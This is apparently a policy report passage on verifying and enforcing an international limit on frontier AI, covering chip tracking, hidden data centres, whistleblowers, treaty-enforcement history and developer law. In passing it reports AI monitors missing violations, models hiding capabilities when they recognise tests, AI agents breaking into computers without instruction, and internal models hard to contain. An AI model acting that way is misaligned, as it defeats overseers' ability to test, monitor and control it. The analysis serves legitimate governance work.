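Inspectors would also have to notice missing chips quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. The gap strongly suggests smuggling, but Epoch AI reported it more than eight months after the last of those servers had moved. In Gan's example, a country that started cheating two years into a pause would need less than six months to catch up.

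Starting to track chips early would make the search for hidden ones easier. The total computing power of newly sold chips has been doubling about every nine months. If that continued, chips made since tracking began would account for about half of the world's AI compute after nine months and three quarters after 18. Older chips would matter less and less if the race continued, but they would remain a large share of the world's AI compute under a halt that also stopped chip production.

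### Finding hidden data centres

In early 2026 the world's AI chips had as much computing power as about 20.2 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the rest, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of these too with more work, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

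The limit can be enforced only as accurately as chips can be counted. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the group corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents to the total, as many as might be missing altogether. A government could get better figures by requiring companies to declare their chips, but it would still have to tell a hidden cluster from a mistake in the records.

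Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips in publicly catalogued facilities at 15%. That figure dates from late 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by 3 December 2026 the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. If a research group can locate this much using satellite images, building permits and company statements, governments should be able to find nearly all the large sites that nobody is hiding.

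A large AI data centre is recognisable from above by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. These features are less distinctive at smaller sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of what outsiders could find.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | If nobody hides it | If somebody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Outsiders can find it | Hard to hide, but outsiders cannot rule it out |
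| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | Outsiders can usually find it | Outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or supermarket | Outsiders may well miss it | Outsiders would probably miss it |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | It looks like nothing in particular | Outsiders would probably miss it |

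The 10 MW limit comes from a single test of an automated classifier, which recognised every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Epoch AI warns that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Satellites could therefore miss some sites well above 10 MW even if nobody tried to hide them.

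Electricity records help identify large data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do the same. At 0.1 MW, the candidates include millions of ordinary businesses. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of a million such customers, inspectors would have 10,000 buildings to visit unnecessarily.

How much these limits matter depends on what the agreement forbids. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days but take nearly eight years to reach 10^27. A site ten times larger would reach 10^27 in nine and a half months. At present, inspectors could therefore enforce a limit of 10^27 by finding only the sites that are hardest to hide, and they would have months to do so. Enforcing a limit of 10^24 would require a nearly complete count of the world's chips before the agreement starts.

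### Whistleblowers and spies

Even a well-hidden data centre needs people to build, supply and run it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding secret projects, and both are available now. An agreement could pay informants as well as offer them asylum, as MIRI's draft would. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

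The chance that someone exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, a project known to 100 people has a 63% chance of exposure that year, while one known to 20 has an 18% chance. The real chances may be much lower, because a government can pick loyal staff and threaten those who talk. The first senior scientist to defect from the Soviet germ-weapons programme did so in 1989, 17 years after Moscow signed the ban on such weapons. AI could make exposure even less likely by doing the work of people who might otherwise have talked.

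Inspectors can question staff as well as waiting for them to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview people at the sites they visit. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that the tests work reliably for screening.

American and Soviet arms treaties let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with them. National intelligence could similarly cover places inspectors may not enter. However, publishing the evidence may reveal how a government collected it, and if the government keeps it secret, other countries have only its word that a violation occurred.

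None of these methods has to be very good on its own if they work independently. Three methods that each had a 12% chance of exposing a project in time would together have about a 32% chance, just enough to deter cheating in Gan's example. But they are unlikely to be fully independent, because a state that can keep its staff silent is probably also good at keeping out spies.

### Checking a ban on research

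MIRI's draft treaty would also forbid research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Such research can leave far fewer physical traces than a training run. Scher, who helped write the draft, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The draft would let anyone run up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, so people could legally own enough chips for many of the forbidden experiments.

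Larger experiments are easier to catch. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so a research group that wants to improve the best models eventually needs more chips. If it tried to use a monitored cluster, inspectors could review its training code for unfamiliar methods. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, although it would not catch a group that has its own large hidden cluster.

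Scher lists 28 possible measures in all. Several would apply to organisations that are already known to have the skills for forbidden research:

- Auditors could work permanently inside them, as American nuclear inspectors have done at every US power plant since 1978.
- Researchers could register their plans beforehand and submit their results for review before publishing them.
- AI tools could read code and experiment logs, and alert a person only when something looked forbidden.
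- Outside testers could look for improvements in a model that its declared training did not explain.

With the AI tools, companies would not have to show most of their work to foreign officials. But inspectors would need to know that the tools had seen everything and that nobody had fooled the tools. Even in tests, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when used as a monitor. Testing models for unexplained improvements has a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

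A ban would discourage a lot of research even if inspectors could not detect violations. Most companies and investors obey the law, and Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That drop would slow research less once AI could do most of the work. If AI made the remaining researchers ten times as productive, a tenth of the former effort could keep up the old pace, as long as the researchers had enough chips for their experiments.

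Automation would also change what inspectors had to look for. They could monitor AI agents much more closely than people without violating anyone's rights, but agents are easy to copy and much harder to find if they run on undeclared chips. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for a research ban too, since a hidden cluster could run both the experiments and the AI agents doing the research.

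The measures could do harm. A government could use pre-publication review to suppress legitimate science, or it could look for dissidents with software meant for monitoring researchers. Whistleblower programmes carry less of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

### When dangerous AI needs fewer chips

All of these methods become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable AI with less compute. If a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today and that amount falls threefold each year, an estimate cited in MIRI's proposal, the hidden site needed to reach it within a year would quickly get smaller.

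| When training starts | FLOP needed | Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^27 | 100,000 | 9.5 months |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10,000 | 10.5 months |
| In four years | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1,000 | 12 months |

On these assumptions, a site that is hard to hide today could be replaced within two years by one at the limit of satellite detection, and within four years by one that looks like part of a supermarket. Better chips would speed this up by fitting more computing power into the same building.

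The same trend affects chips that inspectors already monitor, though less severely. Inspectors would have to watch many more clusters, and the small amount of work they cannot account for from their measurements would be enough to train something more dangerous. Smugglers would need to divert fewer chips from the supply chain. Eventually a simpler factory might make good enough chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

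Decentralised training, in which chips at several sites work on one model, makes hidden data centres even harder to find, because satellites look for large buildings and the chips no longer need to be in one. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. They would therefore track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding buildings. Limits on outside connections would help with chips inspectors know about, but not with hidden ones.

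Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep any fixed level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They think it can give governments time to learn what the newest AI does and build defences before others have it. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or the experiments that make training cheaper, but limits on experiments would be among the hardest rules to verify.

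## Whether a violation can be punished or reversed

Finding a hidden data centre achieves little unless other states can make its owner stop. Within a country, a court can order a company to switch off its machines, and the police can enforce the order. But states have no police above them, and international courts can usually judge only states that accept their authority.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling. When Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution.

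The Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council therefore cannot act against the United States or China, the two countries most able to build dangerous AI, and it seldom acts against a government that one of the five protects. Baruch wanted to abolish this veto for atomic weapons in 1946, and MIRI's draft treaty would recreate it.

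### The tools and what they need

Governments can still act outside the Council, alone or in groups. They have six main tools, which need quite different conditions to work.

| Tool | What it needs | Use against a breach of an AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits, such as access to technology | Something the violator wants and cannot get elsewhere | Good against countries without a leading developer |
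| Trade measures | Agreement among the main suppliers or customers | Good for chips, but slow |
| Broad sanctions, such as freezing assets | Years of support from most large economies, and no rich protector | Probably too slow |
| Matching the violation | The ability to restart quickly, and a believable willingness to do so | Fast, but it revives the race |
| Sabotage | A known target, a way in, and a violator that cannot soon rebuild | Gains time |
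| Force | A complete list of targets, and a violator that cannot retaliate unbearably | Destroys buildings and chips, but not copies of a model |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies first on benefits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that states that give up nuclear weapons get access to civil nuclear technology, which they can lose if they violate the treaty. MIRI's draft treaty offers a similar bargain. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant countries with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

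States can punish a violation without an institution by matching it. In the simplest agreement that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes, the devices on the chips only verify what each state is doing. The penalty for a violation is that the other states would probably stop complying too, which would leave everyone in more danger.

### Do treaties need punishment?

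Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about how much punishment matters to treaty compliance. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom break a treaty because they expect to gain from it. In their view, officials follow treaties largely out of routine, because they have no time to reconsider every commitment. A treaty also reflects the interests of the states that negotiated it, since none of them had to sign.

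On this view, most breaches have more ordinary causes. Two governments read an unclear text differently, a weak state cannot control its own companies, or the economy changes in ways nobody could prevent. Sanctions do not address these causes. They are also costly and hard to organise, and their effect is doubtful. Supporters of this "managerial" approach prefer to clarify the rules, help struggling states with money and expertise, and make everyone's conduct easier to see.

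In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance is generally high but argued that governments may comply without enforcement because they sign treaties that require little of them. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979, for instance, would have let the number of American and Soviet nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%.

A treaty's depth can be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In one model that uses this measure, two countries with 100% tariffs agree to cut them. If the cut is 5%, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even the threat of ending the deal permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

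The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was a deep agreement with little enforcement. Japan broke it systematically, and one of its cruisers was 20% larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers also exceeded their limit. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations and did little about those it knew of.

An agreement to report AI incidents would be shallow, so a managerial approach would probably suit it. A strict limit on advanced AI would be very deep, since MIRI's draft, for example, would forbid training runs of a size that companies had already exceeded. It would also restrict a much larger industry than the ozone treaty did. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that the AI industry is roughly 30 times the size of the market for the chemicals that treaty banned.

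Some breaches of even a deep AI agreement would be honest mistakes. A company might not report the compute it used to generate training data because the agreement did not say whether to count it. Inspectors would need a calm way to settle such cases. Baker and colleagues suggest requesting clarification and conducting focused investigations before demanding that a computing cluster be paused.

But the managerial approach also accepts some cheating. Chayes and Chayes would judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is good enough for its purpose. That is reasonable for pollution, where the damage depends on total emissions. But if one secret project could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, 99% compliance might not be enough.

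A decisive lead would also weaken punishment itself. Suppose a cheat makes a one-off gain, and losing the agreement then costs it an amount *c* in every later period. Downs and colleagues assume that each period counts for 95% as much as the one before, so losing the agreement for ever costs 19*c*. Now add a chance *h* in each period that the cheat's lead becomes decisive and nobody can punish it any more. If *x* is 0.95(1 − *h*), the whole punishment is worth

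*cx* / (1 − *x*).

With *h* at 10%, this falls from 19*c* to 5.9*c*. At 50% it is only 0.9*c*, so cheating would be worthwhile even if it gained only as much as one period of cooperation.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of three governments that looked after the treaty documents. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

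In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. American officials suspected the cause and asked for an explanation. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got strong evidence of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

The American and British governments then complained privately, because they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's help in ending the Cold War and were reluctant to embarrass him. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the germ-weapons programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it, and Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories. Disputes over access to military sites ended the visits within a few years. Nobody punished Moscow, and the United States still accuses Russia of having a germ-weapons programme.

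### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When IAEA inspectors analysed samples in 1992, they found that the country had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

North Korea suspended its decision to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. The United States considered bombing the country's reactor but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments.

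North Korea then expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, left the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea said one day was enough because it had already served the rest in 1993. The UN does not recognise the exit as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but this has made no practical difference. The Security Council imposed its first major sanctions in October 2006, three years and nine months after the exit and five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea has since tested five more bombs.

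### Iran up to and during the 2026 war

Iran's case began more promisingly. An exiled opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, and the Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006. Under a 2015 deal, Iran exported 97% of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted unusually thorough inspections, according to *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* (Bunn, 2026). The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and Iran later enriched uranium almost to weapons grade.

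The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal found a clever way around the Security Council veto. If another party to the deal complained of a serious breach by Iran, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not block the sanctions alone.

Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" clause in August 2025. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but only four members voted for it and nine voted against (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). The sanctions returned that weekend, but the clause could not force countries to apply them. *Snapback*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicted that Russia and China would refuse to apply the sanctions, which would encourage other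 countries to ignore them too.

Iran responded by halting an agreement on renewed inspections. It formally cancelled the agreement in November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

By then Israel and the United States had already used force. The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants, but Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Inspectors have also lost track of more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre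 in Vienna.

The United States and Israel started a much larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026. After three months, the IAEA's assessment of Iran's nuclear programme had barely changed (The Algemeiner, *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*). In May, Bunn judged that Iran still had enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten bombs and a government more determined to build them. By mid-November, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only an undamaged power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

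### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces attacked suburbs of Damascus with the nerve agent sarin on 21 August 2013, killing hundreds of people. Videos of the victims appeared within hours, and UN inspectors already in the city confirmed the use of sarin. The United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, 24 days after the attack, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons.

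By June 2014 Syria had handed over all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. This was a success for coercive diplomacy, but the declaration was incomplete. Government forces also dropped chlorine on towns, and in April 2017 they used sarin again.

Russia, Syria's ally, then used its veto to block sanctions and to shut down the UN investigation that was identifying the attackers. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017 and struck other sites with Britain and France in 2018. In 2021 members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights. The Assad government kept some of its chemical programme until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new government invited inspectors to look for what was left.

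### The ozone treaty and the missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 backed its rules with penalties and financial help from early on. Members could not trade CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop production on time, other members restricted its exports and donors paid to close its factories. Russian production ended in 2000.

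The Montreal Protocol required all members to stop making CFC-11, used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. An environmental group soon found Chinese foam makers that admitted using it because it was cheaper. In 2019 scientists used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

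China's government had already begun inspecting factories and destroying illegal production equipment. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019, to about their level before the rise. The other members did not sanction China.

Downs and colleagues regard the original protocol as shallow, so this treaty's success would not surprise them. Most of the early cuts came before governments had ratified it. They may underrate the trade ban, which was meant to deter countries from staying out, since a deterrent that works is seldom used in full. But they are right that giving up CFCs was a smaller sacrifice than giving up a nuclear weapon.

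### Why some responses worked

The table compares how long each violation lasted. Some starting dates are approximate, because the violators kept them secret.

| Case | Violation began | Others had strong evidence | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Early 1970s | 1989 | Russia's new government, partly, from 1992 |
| North Korean plutonium | About 1990 | 1992 | A deal, from 1994 to 2002; nothing since |
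| Iranian enrichment | 1980s | 2002 | A deal limited it from 2015; bombing damaged the plants in 2025 |
| Syria's undeclared chemicals | 2013 | 2014 onwards | The government's fall in 2024 |
| CFC-11 in China | About 2012 | 2018 | Chinese enforcement, by 2019 |

These results depended less on the size of the penalty than on how much each government valued what it would lose by complying. China faced no sanctions over CFC-11, but it had little reason to protect a few companies whose cheap foam brought it almost no benefit. North Korea's leaders have faced some of the harshest sanctions in the world, and no trade deal could match the bomb's value to them because they believed it would keep them in power.

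A violator must also expect to benefit from complying. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme to have sanctions lifted, then lost most of that relief when the United States left the deal. Any government asked to dismantle such a programme or give up a lead in AI will remember this.

Powerful allies protected violators, but not always. Russia helped to remove chemical weapons from Syria, its ally, in 2013, when the likely alternative was an American attack. It vetoed penalties later, after the threat had faded. In Syria, the threat of force was most useful when it came with an offer that the government could accept without losing power.

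Actual force achieved less, since it damaged Iran's plants but also caused inspectors to lose track of the most dangerous material. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that before the war, American presidents had slowed Iran's nuclear programme with negotiated inspections, export controls, sanctions and a cyberattack. None of these ended the programme, but inspectors could still see much of what remained.

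### Chips as leverage

The ability to withhold chips gives an AI agreement more leverage than most of these treaties had. Scher estimates, a little speculatively, that about three factories make the main processors for all advanced AI chips. The governments hosting these factories could stop sales to a violator without going through the Security Council. Few countries could replace the supply, and a data centre without new chips soon falls behind. If everyone else's computing power doubles every six months, a country that gets no new chips will see its computing power relative to theirs fall to a quarter of its starting level after a year.

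Cutting off a violator's chip supply does not affect the chips it already has, which may be enough to finish a forbidden training run. The threat of a cut-off works best against a government that is still deciding whether to cheat and expects to need new chips for years.

The United States has also used up part of this leverage against China by banning sales of the best chips, because China has less to fear from losing a supply it does not legally have. An agreement could restore the leverage by offering China those chips for monitored use and threatening to stop deliveries after a breach. American supporters of export controls would strongly oppose this, because the chips would help China whether or not the agreement lasted.

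### Acting before it is too late

In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start of a pause can catch up within 12 months, and one that cheats two years later can catch up within six. Every remedy in the table took longer. The quickest, the 1994 deal with North Korea, came about four years after the violation began and later collapsed. The quickest that lasted, for CFC-11, took about seven years. Most of that delay was in detection, so better monitoring would help a great deal. But responses can be slow even after a violation is known. The Security Council took almost four years to impose major sanctions on North Korea after it openly left the NPT. Agreement on Syria's disarmament took 24 days, but that was exceptional.

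Governments could save time by agreeing on responses in advance and making them automatic. The snapback clause did this for sanctions, and chips could make automatic responses work better. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests revoking the licences that chips need to run. If each chip needed a new digital licence every 30 days, and both the United States and China had to approve the renewal, either country could punish a violator by not approving its renewals. If the renewal dates were spread evenly, half of the violator's licensed chips would stop within 15 days.

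This would require new hardware that a government could not tamper with, and it would not affect hidden chips that lack the device. It would also let each power shut down much of the other's economy over a false alarm or an unrelated dispute. A safer version might first slow the connections between chips, which would stop large training runs but let hospitals and banks keep using AI.

Working out who is responsible could also delay a response. Baker and colleagues point out that a cloud company, its customer or a government behind either of them might be to blame for a forbidden run. Inspectors could demand that the cluster pause before they establish who is to blame, since a pause does not require proof of guilt. Penalties could wait for the investigation.

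A government can also escape punishment by legally leaving the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He favours a short period because a long wait would endanger a member that had to leave to stay ahead of an outsider. The 12 months in MIRI's draft would better protect the remaining members from a state that wanted to race. Neither period helps much if the state has been preparing secretly, as North Korea had.

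### A model that nobody can take back

Punishing a violation is easier than reversing it. Syria's declared chemicals were in tanks that ships could carry away. Even Iran's missing uranium is a fixed amount, so inspectors would know if they had found all of it.

A trained AI model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Finding and deleting one copy does not show that no others exist, so a violator could surrender its data centre, pay a fine and keep the model.

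Others could still limit what the violator did with the model, because running it takes chips. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone may own without monitoring under MIRI's draft, have enough memory for a terabyte model. Chip limits could therefore stop a violator from running millions of copies, but not from running a few for codebreaking or weapons research.

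Another remedy would be to make the violator share the model with the other parties. This would remove the violator's lead, so it might be a sensible penalty under an agreement meant only to prevent one country from dominating. But if the agreement exists because nobody can control such a model, sharing it would increase the danger. Supporters of a halt therefore have the strongest reason to intervene before training finishes, which is why their draft permits sabotage and air strikes as a last resort.

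### When the violator is the United States or China

All of these tools are weakest against the two countries that matter most. Finke assumes that great powers without the technology to switch off each other's AI would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But reputation may matter little to leaders who expect superintelligence to end their need to trade and negotiate with other countries.

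The United States and China could punish ordinary breaches by hurting each other economically. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and this helped bring the United States to a trade truce. American allies could refuse to supply chipmaking machines to either country. Such pressure would be expensive for everyone, so governments would probably save it for serious violations.

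A superpower has also reversed a treaty violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 forbade one. The United States later refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take it down. No court or Security Council vote was involved. The political scientist Dai cites evidence that the expectation of punishment also helped some other American–Soviet arms agreements to hold, although they had no formal penalties.

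The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years, and the United States could wait because one radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A secret AI project might leave only months to respond. The quickest response would then be to match the violation, so each power would want to keep its chips, staff and plans ready to restart AI development. Such readiness might deter cheating, but it would also make it easier for either government to break the agreement first.

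If it were too late to match the violator, the remaining choices would be sabotage or an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on the same two options. The United States chose not to bomb North Korea's reactor in 1994, when North Korea had at most one or two nuclear weapons. Attacking a rival's data centre would carry a much greater risk of nuclear war, and an American or Chinese president would accept that risk only if they believed the data centre was far more dangerous than that reactor.

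## Companies, small groups and AI systems as rule-breakers

Before an American or Chinese president threatened the other country over a secret AI project, they would need to know that its government was behind the project. Companies, individuals and AI agents can't sign treaties, yet private companies train the leading models, anyone can download an open-weight model, and AI agents have broken into computers that nobody told them to attack.

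### How a treaty reaches those who did not sign it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty places no duty on companies that make centrifuges. Member governments control them through their own export laws and licences. An AI treaty would work the same way. Each government would promise to keep to a limit, pass a law imposing it on developers, and give a regulator the power to enforce it. A company that exceeded the limit would break national law, but its government would break the treaty only if it had not done what it promised.

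Governments have promised very little so far. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the convention contains no duties aimed at general-purpose models, so it added no such duties in the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed it. South Africa had no relevant rules of any kind, and withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. A developer that wanted to avoid a treaty could move to such a country if it could get chips there.

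International law also determines when a state is responsible for someone else's actions. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts and governments widely accept although they are not a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) examines how the articles might apply to AI agents.

| Who runs the agent | Does the state answer for what it does? |
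|---|---|
| A ministry, army or other state body | Yes, even if the agent exceeds its instructions |
| A company using public powers that the law has given it | Yes, even if the agent exceeds its instructions |
| A company or group that the state instructs or controls | Yes, for the conduct under the state's instructions or control |
| A company acting for itself | No, but the state must take reasonable care to prevent harm abroad |
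| Anyone whose conduct the state later adopts as its own | Yes, as far as the state adopts it |

A government's control over a private group is hard to prove. In its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice did not hold the United States responsible for abuses committed by the rebels it supported, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of those operations. A government could take advantage of this difficulty by letting a friendly company run a forbidden AI project without written orders.

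The duty of reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, partly closes this gap. But a state can meet this duty even if its efforts fail, so a government with a decent law and regular inspections might owe nothing for an accident it could not have foreseen. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a stricter treaty could hold states responsible for any violation by an agent operating from their territory.

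Under space law, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed, after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris there in 1978. A similar rule for AI would give governments a strong reason to supervise developers. But because the leading developers are American, the United States would bear most of the liability and would probably be the hardest country to persuade.

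### What the law already demands of developers

An AI treaty could build on several existing laws. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. Some US states have gone further than Congress. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the rules in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes those in Illinois.

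| Law | In force | What it demands of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
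| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The maximum European penalty is much heavier than New York's, which is $1 million for a first violation. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million.

None of these laws caps how capable a model may be. An agreement could use the reports and audits they require, but governments would have to add limits on capability. The reporting rules also have gaps. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into a foreign ministry's systems without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify. Even if it did,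 the developer would have to report it to California's emergency office, not to the foreign government.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Laws and agreements that take effect when a company releases a model miss some of the most important models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

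The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the main point in its reply to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

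States might agree to test every model before its release, and to pause once a model can do AI research without people. A company could still keep such a model to itself, use thousands of copies to design the next one, and release only weaker models. It would be obeying the agreement but defeating its purpose. Companies usually want to sell their best products, but that matters less when a model is more valuable for research than for sale.

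Secret models also make it harder to tell who is ahead. If the United States appears to lead China by six months, judging by released models, but American companies are holding back models four months ahead of their public ones while Chinese companies release everything, the real lead is ten months. A rival government that cannot see the real lead may assume it is even larger and speed up its own AI development.

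An agreement would therefore have to apply from the start of training and cover internal use. California's law already does a little of this by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess the risk of catastrophe from using their own models internally.

### Why competitors hesitate to agree on limits

If employees and executives are worried, the companies might agree to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. Customers who win a lawsuit can collect three times their losses.

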